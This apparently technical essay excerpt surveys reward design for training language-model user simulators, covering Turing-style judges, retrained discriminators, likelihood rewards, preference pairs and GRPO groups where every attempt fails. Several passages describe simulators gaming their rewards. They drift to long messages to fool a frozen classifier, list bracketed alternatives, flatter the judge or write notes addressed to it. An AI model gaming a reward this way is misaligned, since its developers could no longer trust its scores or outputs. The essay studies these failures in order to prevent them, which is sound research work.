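On Chat, the Turing reward beat the warm start (p = 0.044) and the similarity reward (p = 0.022). On Reddit, it beat the warm start (p = 0.0095) but did not differ significantly from the similarity reward (p = 0.61). With four comparisons, a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.0125, and only the Reddit gain over the warm start meets that threshold.

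The Reddit gain is also easier to interpret. If a simulator were indistinguishable from the real user, people would pick it half the time. On Reddit, the Turing reward raised the simulator from .41 to that level. On Chat, the simulator was already at that level after the warm start, and the Turing reward raised it further, so people preferred its replies to real ones. By the reasoning behind the cap, this is a mild warning sign. The simulator may have fitted the participants' idea of how a user writes more closely than real users did.

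Claude Sonnet 4.6, a judge from a different company that was not used in training, also rated the Turing-trained simulator highest on both collections. The simulator also led on task-oriented dialogues it had not trained on, such as booking a ride, averaging 3.86 on the seven-point scale, compared with 3.65 for the similarity reward and 3.27 for the warm start. So the gains aren't just a quirk of the training judge, although Sonnet used similar criteria and could miss some of the same flaws.

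### Letting one fault cancel the rest

A simulator that has to carry out a task over several turns needs more than a human tone. Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0 on whole conversations with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \cdot (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its task intent word for word, repeats one of its earlier messages or slips into the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. A program checks for the first two faults before a judge model evaluates the conversation. Coverage ranges from 0 to 1. Naturalness is 1 if the discriminator classifies the conversation as real and 0 otherwise. Termination is +0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after conveying every sub-goal, −0.2 if it ends it before then, and 0 if it never ends it.

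Some invented conversations about a task with four sub-goals show how the parts interact.

| Simulated user | Quality | Coverage | Naturalness | Termination | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conveys everything naturally but slips into the assistant's role once | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Lists all four sub-goals in one polished message, then ends | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | +0.2 | 1.2 |
| Sounds human, conveys two sub-goals, leaves early | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
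| Sounds human, conveys all four over several turns, then ends | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | +0.2 | 2.2 |

The reward is multiplied by quality, so no amount of coverage can make up for a role switch. The other three parts are added together, so a gain in one can still offset a loss in another. In the table, a conversation that covers half the task in a human voice scores slightly higher than one that covers the whole task in an assistant's voice. A conversation that covers the whole task in a human voice scores far higher than either, but this only helps training if the simulator sometimes produces one like it.

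The coverage part is also harder to exploit because the simulator receives only a general task intent, such as planning topics for a cybersecurity workshop, while the coverage judge has a list of sub-goals. A simulator that just paraphrases its intent therefore scores badly. A model first extracted the sub-goals from the real conversations, but these were often too specific for anyone to infer from the intent, so Gul and colleagues had the model rewrite them in more general terms.

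This makes the simulator guess what the real user wanted, so a plausible simulated user who wants something else scores lower. Extra guesses still can't lower the coverage score, so the simulator could exploit it by listing every likely request. Only the naturalness reward discourages this.

### Retraining the discriminator

The naturalness reward depends on a small classifier, and an early version of the recipe trained it only once. Within 75 steps, the simulator was getting the maximum naturalness reward with much longer messages and shorter conversations. The classifier had been trained only on conversations from the warm-started simulator, so it had no examples of this behaviour and had not learned to mark it as fake.

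Gul and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier every 25 steps during a 156-step run. Each time, they train it on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. Half of the training data comes from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in training. If the simulator has found a new trick, the next classifier is trained on examples of it labelled as simulated, and the trick no longer raises the reward. The older half ensures that the classifier still detects earlier tricks.

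The team ran every version of the classifier on conversations from every stage of training. As one would hope, the classifiers detected conversations from earlier simulators but missed those from later ones. Retraining the classifier also helps keep the simulator's outputs varied.

The team tested each part of the recipe by training more simulators with other rewards and measuring how often their conversations passed as natural. They counted a conversation as valid if it also met the quality criteria, ended properly and covered at least 80% of the sub-goals.

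| Naturalness reward | Naturalness pass rate | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start only, no reinforcement learning | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| Frozen discriminator | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Judge rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Judge picking the real conversation from a pair | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| None | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Retrained discriminator (full recipe) | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 100% | 80.2% |

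Reinforcement learning with no naturalness reward lowered the pass rate from 68.2% to 42.0%, because the simulator was rewarded only for conveying the task. Adding a poor naturalness reward lowered it further. With either prompted judge, coverage was still above 91% and quality above 96%, both higher than with the full recipe, so a developer who looked only at those figures would have chosen the wrong model.

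The full recipe mainly raised coverage, from 76% to 88%, without making the simulator sound less human. Naturalness hardly improved over the warm start, and a classifier trained specifically on the finished simulator could still usually identify it.

The discriminator usefully overlaps with the coverage reward, because it reads the task intent along with the user's messages, and real users nearly always pursue their intent to the end. Without the coverage and termination rewards, coverage was still 89.8% and the pass rate rose to 81.2%. However, only 30% of those conversations ended properly, and only 19% were valid.

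This design takes much less compute to run than a 397-billion-parameter judge, but it needs a large collection of real conversations, and it defines "human" as whatever that collection contains. UserLM-2.0 was trained on WildChat, a set of conversations with a public chatbot. A discriminator trained on those conversations would give a low score to a natural-sounding customer on a bank's help line.

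### Rewarding the words people used

As an alternative to their judge, Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the simulator for making the real next turn more probable. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning unless the simulator reasons before replying, in which case the training objective takes some derivation because the probability of a reply depends on the reasoning it happened to generate.

Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the real next turn and $z$ a line of reasoning. The probability of the real turn is an average over everything the simulator might have thought:

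$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, since there are far too many possible lines of reasoning. However, the logarithm is a concave function, so the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. This is Jensen's inequality, and it gives

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[p(y \mid x, z)\big] \ \geq\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

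where $z$ comes from the simulator's own reasoning. A few samples are enough to estimate the right-hand side, and raising it pushes up a floor under the quantity that matters. If one line of reasoning gives the real turn a probability of 0.4 and another, equally likely, gives it 0.1, the left-hand side is log 0.25, or −1.39. The right-hand side is −1.61.

The simulator's parameters affect both the reasoning and the reply, so the gradient has two terms:

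$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[(\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the real turn, with the sampled reasoning as extra context. The second term applies reinforcement learning to the reasoning, making sampled reasoning more likely if it predicted the real turn better than the baseline $b$, which in practice is the average over a group of 16 samples.

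The reward here depends only on the probability that the simulator assigns to the real person's words after its reasoning. The simulator's own replies don't affect it, so none of the exploits from the judge-based runs, such as bracketed alternatives and flattery, can work. Probabilities also have to sum to 1, so the simulator can only make one reply more likely by making others less likely.

The objective also rewards the simulator for matching the mix of replies that real users give. Suppose that at a given point in a conversation, 70% of users answer the assistant's question and 30% ask one of their own. If the simulator answers with probability $q$, its expected score is $0.7 \log q + 0.3 \log(1 - q)$, which is highest at $q = 0.7$. A judge that scored answers slightly higher than questions would push $q$ towards 1.

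The lower bound introduces its own distortion, though. It discourages reasoning that commits to an intention, although people often decide what they want before they write. Suppose real users answer 70% of the time and ask 30% of the time. One simulator's reasoning settles on answering or asking in those same proportions, and its reply follows that choice 99% of the time. Its replies have almost exactly the right mix, but whenever its choice differs from the real user's, the real turn gets a probability of only 1%, which the bound penalizes heavily. Its expected score is −1.94. A simulator that keeps both options open in its reasoning and then answers 70% of the time scores −0.61.

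Gandhi and colleagues also found that a larger KL penalty caused training to collapse, and they eventually removed the penalty. They clipped the reward so that a few extremely improbable turns could not dominate an update. They note that these lessons came from trial and error, not controlled comparisons.

Wang and colleagues tried the likelihood reward as a baseline but left it out of the human study because Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its replies below those from the similarity and Turing rewards. This was an incomplete test of the method, because they dropped the supervised part of the objective to make training more stable and reinforced only the reasoning. They also kept a small KL penalty of 0.001. Their objection to the principle still stands, since the likelihood reward gives no credit for a reply the person could equally well have written but didn't.

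### Better matching, and scores for inner states

A matching judge can also charge for padding. The similarity reward that Wang and colleagues adapted from HumanLM, an earlier simulator, asks the judge to pick out one to three key points in the real reply. It rates how well the simulated reply reflects each one and averages the ratings to get $C$. It then sets a penalty $P$ for unsupported, irrelevant or generic additions, and the score is

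$$\max(0,\ C - P)$$

In the earlier train example, the reply that listed two towns and three budgets would still score well on $C$, but a penalty of 0.5 for the invented alternatives would halve its reward. The judge also gives zero to replies that copy the context without quoting it, speak from another person's perspective or answer like an assistant. Simulators trained with this reward did not develop the flattery and monologues that Gandhi and colleagues saw in theirs, and people picked the simulators' replies about half the time. These simulators also had a warm start, so the penalty may not fully explain the results.

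Gul and colleagues describe HumanLM as training a model to match a person's underlying state, such as their goals, opinions and emotions. This answers the objection that one recorded reply is too narrow a target, because the model can choose its own wording, but it also allows the style to drift. In their tests, the only public version of HumanLM used 315 words per sub-goal, compared with 34 for real users, and passed as natural in 1.4% of conversations. That version was trained on opinions, and they had to run it without the personal profile it expects, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method works in its own setting.

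UserLM-R1, the simulated customer from Zhang and colleagues, scores the simulator's reasoning as well as its replies and averages the criteria. Averaging is more forgiving than multiplying, because a customer with full marks on three of four criteria and zero for resisting manipulation scores 0.75 instead of 0. Scoring the reasoning also rewards the simulator for reasoning that looks thoughtful to the judge, even if the reply is no better. *Qwen-AgentWorld* avoids this problem by removing the reasoning before the judge sees the output. The programmatic half of the quality check in UserLM-2.0 serves the same purpose as *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s rule-based reward, on a smaller scale.

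### Preference pairs in place of a running reward

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, limit the simulator's access to the discriminator. They built a simulated user for Ash, a mental health support chatbot, by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on real sessions. They then trained a discriminator that estimates after every user message whether the session so far is real. If $p_t$ is its probability of "real" after message $t$, the message's reward is the change in log-odds:

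$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1 - p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1 - p_{t-1}}$$

A message that raises the discriminator's estimate from 0.50 to 0.59 earns a reward of 0.36, while one that raises it from 0.90 to 0.99 earns 2.40, because a confident discriminator is harder to move. Each message gets its own reward, whereas UserLM-2.0's training gives every message in a conversation the same advantage.

The simulator writes eight alternatives to the messages with the highest and lowest rewards. Zhu and colleagues rank these and keep a pair only if the better message has a positive reward and the worse one a negative reward. They train the simulator on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred message more likely relative to the rejected one. They then train a new discriminator and repeat the process. Over three rounds, the accuracy of newly trained discriminators fell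 from nearly perfect to nearly random, although each configuration had only one training run.

Zhu and colleagues argue that this structure "naturally prevents reward hacking", because the simulator learns from a fixed set of pairs and can't keep testing outputs against the discriminator. This reduces the opportunity for reward hacking, but the pairs still contain the discriminator's errors, and the study of overoptimization in direct alignment algorithms found the same decline in methods of this kind. A short round with a new discriminator afterwards probably limits the problem more than DPO does.

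The two retraining schemes also make opposite choices about old data. Each new DIAL discriminator is trained only on the latest simulator's sessions. This keeps the preference pairs relevant, but in principle the simulator could return to an exploit from two rounds earlier that the current discriminator was not trained on. Mixing in older conversations, as Gul and colleagues do, guards against this.

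### Debate as a check on the judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. A weak judge may be able to follow an argument about a flaw it would not have found alone. For a simulator, one model could argue that the first reply is the human one, and the other could argue for the second. A debater could then point out that a reply lists three budgets in brackets or contains a note addressed to the judge.

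Debate would help most with exploits that someone can describe. It would help less with naturalness in general, which Gul and colleagues think involves too many unspoken qualities to put into instructions. The debaters would also be learning to persuade the judge, which would put a second source of pressure on it. None of the simulators above used debate in training, so its value here is speculative.

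### Can a prompted judge reward naturalness?

Wang and colleagues improved their simulator with a prompted judge, but Gul and colleagues found that using a prompted judge was worse than using no naturalness reward. Gul and colleagues cite the Turing reward as one approach that harms naturalness, but they didn't test it, and their experiments differ from it in almost every way that could matter.

| | Wang and colleagues | Gul and colleagues, judge variants |
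|---|---|---|
| Judge | 397 billion parameters, with a detailed scoring procedure | 9 billion parameters, with three examples and no reasoning |
| What it scores | One message after a real conversation | A whole conversation of up to six user messages |
| Comparison | The real reply to the same context | The real conversation for the same intent, or nothing |
| Limit on the score | Capped at 5 out of 7 | None |
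| Limit on length | Penalty outside a band | None |
| Other rewards | None | Coverage, quality and termination |
| Evaluators | Crowd workers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trained classifiers, including a general AI-text detector |

Judge size may be only part of the explanation. The 9-billion-parameter judge was often wrong even before the simulator began to adapt to it, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments with assistants, larger judges only postponed reward hacking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator may learn to exploit a judge's blind spots. Their data and batch size imply roughly 100 updates per collection, so their runs may have ended before this happened.

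The limit on length is at least as plausible an explanation. With the prompted judges, Gul and colleagues' simulators drifted to averages of up to 400 words per message, which a length penalty would have prevented. Training on whole conversations makes the problem even harder, because an odd first message changes everything that follows, whereas with the Turing reward the simulator always starts again from a real conversation.

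Differences between the evaluators could also explain some of the disagreement. A trained classifier can detect patterns that a person reading one pair of replies would miss. The general detector, Pangram, was not used in training, and it ranked the naturalness rewards in the same order as the overall pass rate did, so the failure of the small judges is real. Nobody has applied a similar classifier to the Turing-trained simulator.

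The easiest test would be to train new classifiers to separate real replies from those of each of Wang and colleagues' simulators. If the Turing-trained replies were easier to detect than the warm start's, the two groups' results would agree after all, and the crowd workers would have missed the difference.

If they were harder to detect, the next step would be eight training runs that start from the same warm-started simulator and use the same conversations. The runs would cover every combination of a small or large judge, single messages or whole conversations, and the cap and length band on or off. Each conversation format would also have two controls, one run with no naturalness reward and one with a retrained discriminator. The same crowd workers, held-out judge and newly trained classifiers would evaluate every simulator. If training with the small judge beat the no-reward control once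 the cap and length band were added, missing limits would explain the failure that Gul and colleagues saw. If only the large judge beat that control, judge size would be the main factor. If both judges helped with single messages but did harm over whole conversations, prompted judges would be usable only where a real reply is available for comparison.

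## Groups in which every attempt fails

A reward can only reinforce conversations that the simulator produces. The reward for UserLM-2.0 is highest for a conversation that covers the whole task and sounds human, but on a difficult task, eight attempts may include no such conversation. If the reward is pass or fail, all eight then score 0, and the simulator learns nothing from them about how to pass.

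With pass-or-fail rewards, the advantage formula reduces to two values. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group pass,

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

With one pass in a group of eight, the passing rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With four passes, the values are +1 and −1. When no rollout passes, every advantage is zero, and only the weak KL penalty still acts on the simulator.

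Let $p$ be the probability that a single rollout passes. The rollouts in a group are independent samples from the same starting point, so

$$P(\text{all fail}) = (1-p)^G$$

The chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is 0.4% when the pass rate is 50%, 43% when it is 10%, and 92% when it is 1%.

### Several judges for one conversation

Simulated conversations often fail because they have to satisfy several judges at once. Gul and colleagues count a conversation as valid only if it passes on quality, termination, coverage and naturalness. Their warm-started model met the quality criteria in 75.9% of conversations, ended 62.5% of them and passed for human in 68.2%. If these results were independent, about 32% of conversations would meet all three conditions, before counting coverage. The measured rate for all four was 27.8%.

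Longer conversations are harder to pass because one bad message can fail the whole conversation. If each message had a 10% chance of containing a fault, only 53% of six-message conversations would have no faults. Longer tasks also give the simulator more to leave out.

The warm-started model's validity falls steeply as the number of sub-goals rises. The table shows what would happen if validity were the only reward and each group had eight rollouts, the group size used to train UserLM-2.0.

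| Sub-goals in the task | Valid conversations | Groups that all fail | Groups that all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | under 0.1% | 27% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 3 | 24% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 15% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 11% | 39% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 6% | 61% | under 0.1% |
| 7 | 3% | 78% | under 0.1% |

At seven sub-goals, nearly four in five groups would give the simulator no signal. This estimate comes from evaluation results, not from training records. The real reward was graded, so attempts within most groups that failed on validity would still have received different scores.

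### Why the average pass rate is misleading

The average all-fail rate over the seven rows is about 31%. A developer who knew only the average pass rate, 29%, would have expected about 7%, from $(1 - 0.29)^8$. The test set has fewer tasks with one or seven sub-goals than with other numbers, but weighting the rows by size only lowers the 31% to 28%.

The gap is another case of Jensen's inequality. The curve $(1-p)^G$ bends upwards, so its average over many tasks is at least as high as its value at the average $p$. Easy tasks raise the average pass rate without making hard tasks easier. The same applies within each row, since some tasks with seven sub-goals are harder than others. The 78% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

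In mathematics training, groups can be all wrong or all right much more often than the average accuracy would suggest. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 800 groups from one run, which trained a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with four answers per group. Every answer was wrong in 55% of the groups and right in another 15%, so the reward had no effect on training in about 69% of groups. With an average accuracy of about 25%, only 32% would be expected if every problem were equally hard.

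They also estimate that 90% of groups would tie if each had only two answers, but this is probably too high. Their figures match what would result from estimating each problem's pass rate from two attempts. A problem the model solves half the time would then look impossible a quarter of the time, because both attempts would fail. The count from groups of four doesn't depend on these estimates.

More training does not necessarily reduce the number of ties. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a run on MATH, a harder collection of problems, with tied groups in 59% of training steps, even with eight answers per group. The share rose from 54% early in the run to 62% late. This count includes groups in which every answer was right, so some of the rise may have come from problems the model had learned to solve.

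### Graded scores and the least bad failure

The obvious remedy is to give partial credit. In the earlier example, a discriminator rated four failed conversations at 0.02, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. If the simulator received these ratings as rewards instead of four zeros, the advantages would be −1.17, −0.70, +0.49 and +1.38, and training would reinforce most strongly the conversation that came closest to passing.

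This works if differences between the scores reflect differences in quality. But the formula keeps only the scores' relative standing within a group, so two very different groups can get the same advantages.

| Judge's scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2.25 | 0.43 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2 | 1.73 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

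The simulator receives exactly the same update from both groups. In the first, the judge rated all four conversations as poor but gave one of them a point more than the others, perhaps by chance. In the second, it rated one conversation as excellent and the other three as terrible.

Suppose four conversations are equally bad and the judge usually gives each a 2, but has a 10% chance of giving a 3. About a third of such groups will have unequal scores, and each of those will produce a full-sized update from noise alone. With eight conversations per group, the share rises to 57%, so larger groups make this problem more common. Random errors slow training but average out over many groups. But if the judge tends to give the extra point to longer conversations, the errors don't average out, and the simulator learns to write more.

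Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would help, because the size of the update would again depend on how far apart the scores were. The first group would get advantages of +0.75 and −0.25, and the second +3 and −1. However, groups with widely spread scores would dominate training.

Even without the division, a failed conversation can receive a positive advantage because the others in its group were worse. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, propose setting a minimum for the baseline:

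$$A_i = r_i - \max(r_{\min},\ \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G))$$

where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest score that counts as acceptable. If that is 4, the group scored 2, 2, 2 and 3 gets advantages of −2, −2, −2 and −1. Training then makes all four conversations less likely, and the worst ones most of all. Once a group's mean rises above 4, the method works like ordinary GRPO without the division, and good conversations compete with one another.

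Garg and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to rate pairs of solutions to coding or mathematics problems. Models trained on either subject did better on the other than their GRPO counterparts. Garg and colleagues say the guarantee makes sense only where correctness is objective. It is objective in mathematics, but not in judging how human a conversation sounds, where one prompted judge may give a 4 and another a 3.

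Rewarding the least bad failure can help if that failure is a step towards a natural conversation. But if it is a single message listing every sub-goal, the simulator may get stuck there, because moving towards a more natural conversation could lower the score at first. The advantages don't show which case applies, so what earns partial credit matters more than the choice of baseline.

Conversations with different graded totals can also tie on one part of the score. Suppose the discriminator for UserLM-2.0 rejects all eight conversations about a seven-part task. Naturalness then adds 0 to each total, so only coverage and termination affect the ranking. The update favours whichever conversation conveyed the most of the task, however artificial it sounds. If the conversations are close on coverage, the ranking may depend on the coverage judge's errors.

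When every rollout passes instead, or every score reaches the cap that Wang and colleagues set, there may be nothing left to correct. But a simulator that has learned to fool a frozen discriminator every time also produces groups that all pass. The naturalness reward then neither strengthens nor removes the trick, and only the other rewards and the KL penalty can move the simulator away from it.

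### Larger groups and resampling

A developer can also keep the pass-or-fail reward and sample more attempts. For tasks with seven sub-goals, every attempt would fail in 61% of groups of 16, 38% of groups of 32 and 14% of groups of 64. Getting the all-fail rate below 10% takes 76 rollouts, compared with nine for tasks with three sub-goals. The number needed is about $2.3/p$, where $p$ is the chance that one attempt passes. For a simulator, each rollout is a whole conversation that the judges then have to score, so 76 rollouts for one task intent is a lot of work to get one usable group.

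Resampling uses extra computation only where it is needed. Yu and colleagues describe how DAPO, a training method from 2025, detects tied groups and samples again, so that the groups it trains on contain both passes and failures. At a pass rate of 3%, getting one such group takes an average of 4.6 groups of eight, or 37 conversations. They also describe GRESO, which predicts from earlier results which prompts will be uninformative and skips them before generating anything. This takes less computation, but if a prediction is wrong, the simulator gets no practice on a task it could have started to learn.

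Neither method makes a hard task easier. If the true pass rate is close to zero, resampling just takes longer to find nothing.

### Which users drop out of training

When a trainer discards tied groups and fills the batch with others, the simulator can get the least practice on the tasks it is worst at. Suppose the seven levels in the earlier table start with equal shares of the batch, 14% each. After the trainer discards ties, tasks with two sub-goals would make up 22% of the batch and tasks with seven sub-goals under 5%.

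The same can happen to types of user. For example, suppose 90% of the starting points describe ordinary customers, whom the simulator plays successfully 40% of the time. The other 10% describe furious customers who write in fragments and change their minds, whom it plays successfully 2% of the time. With groups of eight, 98% of the ordinary customers' groups contain both successes and failures, but only 15% of the furious customers' groups do. After filtering, furious customers make up 1.7% of the training data instead of 10%.

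Rare kinds of user are likely to have low pass rates, because few of them appear in the simulator's warm-start data or among the discriminator's examples labelled as real. The attempts that do pass may also be the mildest, since these look most like the ordinary customers in the discriminator's training data. Training would then make simulated furious customers less furious.

Nie and colleagues describe the underlying bias in their mathematics runs, where mixed groups came mainly from problems of intermediate difficulty. The bias exists even without filtering, since a tied group contributes nothing either way. Filtering makes it harder to notice because every batch is full of informative groups. No one seems to have measured how large the effect is on simulated users.

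A partial solution comes from research on multi-task training. Yu and colleagues report that the rate of tied groups differs drastically between tasks, and that a method called MT-GRPO uses a sampler that preserves each task's share of the batch. A developer could do the same for a simulator by treating each kind of user as a task. In the invented example, this would mean sampling nearly seven groups of furious customers for every one kept. The method would also require labels for the kinds of user, and it could protect only the labelled kinds.

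### Learning from failure alone

Instead of avoiding all-fail groups, a trainer can change the formula so that they count. Nie and colleagues replaced the group's mean with a fixed reference. A right answer always gets an advantage of +1 and a wrong one always gets −1:

$$A_i = 2r_i - 1$$

Training on an all-fail group now makes each of its failed answers less likely. Since probabilities sum to 1, other answers become more likely, including ones that would have passed.

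They prove that this helps on average. For an answer that failed, the average gradient of its log-probability is $\nabla \log(1-p)$. All-fail groups occur with probability $(1-p)^G$, and the advantage of −1 reverses the sign, so their average contribution to the update is

$$-(1-p)^G\, \nabla \log(1-p) = (1-p)^{G-1}\, \nabla p = -\frac{1}{G} \nabla (1-p)^G$$

The update therefore lowers the chance that the whole group fails. The proof leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, which real training usually includes.

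The experiments trained the same model on GSM8K for 200 steps with each formula. The table gives the average accuracy on 1,319 test problems. The untrained model scored 25.5%.

| Group size | Group mean as reference | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% (7 runs) | 73.8% (7 runs) |
| 8 | 81.7% (7 runs) | 85.8% (5 runs) |

With groups of four, the worst run with a fixed reference scored 64.6%, and the best run with the group mean scored 30.6%. A weaker version of the fixed reference, which gives each answer in an all-fail group −1/4 instead of −1, scored 45.9%. This version got some signal from every group, but Nie and colleagues calculated that its average push towards right answers was smaller than the group-mean formula's, so the size of the updates alone doesn't explain the ranking.

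Most of the gap disappeared with groups of eight. This fits the explanation, because larger groups tie less often, but these runs also had a shorter limit on answers and differed in other settings.

The 45-point difference probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned. The untrained model already scored 81.4% on 200 of the problems with random sampling and up to 512 tokens per answer, so much of the rise from 25.5% may reflect learning to finish within the token limit or to give the answer in the expected format. With the same sampling settings, the one model trained with the fixed reference scored 93.2%, and the one model trained with the group mean scored 85.3%.

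The fixed reference's advantage also didn't carry over to MATH-500, a harder test. With groups of eight, the fixed reference averaged 29.3% over three runs, while the group mean averaged 32.3%. A weak model with 2 billion parameters gained nothing on GSM8K from the fixed reference in 200 steps.

That last result points to a limit of the method. The useful part of the update is proportional to $\nabla p$, which equals $p\, \nabla \log p$ and shrinks along with $p$. When almost every attempt fails, the update lowers the probability of eight particular conversations but provides very little information about what a good one would look like. The rest of the update is noise, which is large when every rollout has an advantage of −1.

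The penalty is also crude, because it falls on the good messages in a failed conversation as well as the bad ones. The same problem occurs in mathematics. Yu and colleagues had another model check the steps in wrong answers to 500 problems and found that 51.5% of the steps were correct. Ordinary GRPO also penalizes good steps, but only when another rollout in the group passed, so there is a better example to move towards.

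Some methods use the model's uncertainty to decide which tokens to adjust. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it is high where the model could easily have chosen a different token. When Yu and colleagues replaced the highest-entropy 5% of tokens in correct mathematics answers, accuracy fell more than 3.5 times as much as when they replaced the lowest-entropy 5%. One such method, RL-ZVP, calculates advantages from each token's entropy when all the rewards in a group are equal.

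EP-GRPO compares the model's probability for each token with a reference model's. In a group where every answer is wrong, it most strongly penalizes the tokens the model has become more confident about. The paper that introduces EP-GRPO reports that it is more accurate on mathematics benchmarks than GRPO and several variants.

These methods add little compute because they need no extra rollouts. For a simulator, though, they add no information about people. High entropy may mark the point where a user decides whether to answer a question or ask another, but it doesn't indicate which a real person would do.

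### Helping the simulator to succeed

When every attempt in a group fails, a hint can help the model produce a successful one. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reasoning problems with known solutions. The model first tries each problem without a hint. If every attempt fails, the trainer reveals the first portion of the solution on the next pass through the data, and it reveals more after each further failure. After a success, it removes a portion.

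The model uses the hint to write a new answer. If that answer scores higher than every unaided attempt, the trainer fine-tunes the model to produce it from the original problem without the hint, so the model doesn't come to depend on hints it won't have later.

Whether this is worth the computation depends on two pass rates. Let $p$ be the rate without a hint and $s$ the rate with one, after the unaided attempts have failed. With $K$ unaided attempts and $K_g$ guided ones, the chance of at least one success is

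$$1 - (1-p)^K (1-s)^{K_g}$$

compared with $1 - (1-p)^{K+K_g}$ if all the attempts are unaided. Guidance is better exactly when $s$ exceeds $p$. Suppose a simulator passes 3% of the time alone and 30% of the time with a hint. Eight unaided attempts include a success 22% of the time, while four unaided and four guided ones do so 79% of the time.

The hints also start to shrink fairly early. With eight unaided attempts per problem, they shrink on average once the model's pass rate exceeds 8.3%, because at that rate there is a 50% chance that at least one of the eight attempts succeeds. In a simplified model, Phan and colleagues show that a starting pass rate ten times lower makes unguided training take roughly ten times as long or more, but adds only a modest amount of time to guided training. This assumes that strong hints work reliably.

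For a dialogue simulator, the natural hint is the opening of the real conversation. The simulator could read the person's first two messages and write its own version of the whole conversation. But it might copy them, and copied human text would pass a discriminator easily. It might also pick up details that nobody could infer from the task intent, such as the name of the user's company, and fine-tuning would then teach it to invent such details. The reward would need to penalize overlap with the hint, as Wang and colleagues' judge does for text from the person's history.

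A simulator can learn from a judge's advice without seeing a real conversation. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Ditto on ten tasks that involve simulating people, including writing users' messages. The judge scores each draft and writes feedback on what was wrong, for example that the speaker sounded theatrical or kept repeating a point. The model then revises the draft with this feedback in its prompt, and the drafts and revisions form one group. Training treats the revisions as if the model had written them without the feedback.

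Suppose four drafts all score 1, and their revisions score 1, 3, 1 and 4. The drafts alone would give the simulator nothing to learn from. In the combined group of eight, the mean is 1.63, the two improved revisions get advantages of +1.24 and +2.14, and the other six conversations each get −0.56. Training then moves the simulator towards the two improved revisions. If the feedback doesn't improve any of the revisions, all eight scores are still tied.

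Ditto averaged 0.726 over the ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for ordinary GRPO and 0.533 for the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. It beat GRPO on eight tasks, including both that involve simulating users.

| Task | Untrained model | GRPO | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' messages over a whole conversation (MirrorBench) | 0.547 | 0.683 | 0.713 |
| A single user message (UserLLM) | 0.469 | 0.863 | 0.930 |
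| Playing characters from novels (CoSER) | 0.435 | 0.541 | 0.512 |

Each score comes from about 100 examples, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Some of the gains may also be reward hacking, because GPT-5-nano was the judge in both training and evaluation on every task that needed one except CoSER, which used GPT-5.4. It is a little worrying that Ditto did worse than GRPO on CoSER, the one task with a stronger judge. Written feedback could even speed up hacking, because it shows the simulator exactly what the judge rewards.

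The method also roughly doubles the number of rollouts, while GRPO's group size was not increased comparably. Fewer ties may explain only part of the improvement, since the feedback also helps with drafts that already differ in score.

Sun and colleagues also compared Ditto with a method that fine-tunes the model on good revisions instead of including them in the group. The fine-tuning method did worse on simulated negotiations and other social encounters, and they think this is because noisy feedback made the training unstable. Guided rollouts rely on a similar fine-tuning step, which may work well when a program can check the answer but is riskier when a fallible judge decides which conversations to keep.

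### Rare success and collapse

All-fail groups don't always ruin a run. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 32-billion-parameter model that trained on competition mathematics and earned no reward in 70% of its steps. He nearly stopped the run, but the model was learning steadily from the remaining groups.

Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in public code. The model issued commands over several turns and received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. It rarely fixed a bug, so every attempt in nearly all groups scored 0. Within 30 steps, its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. The run had no KL penalty or other mechanism to keep the outputs varied.

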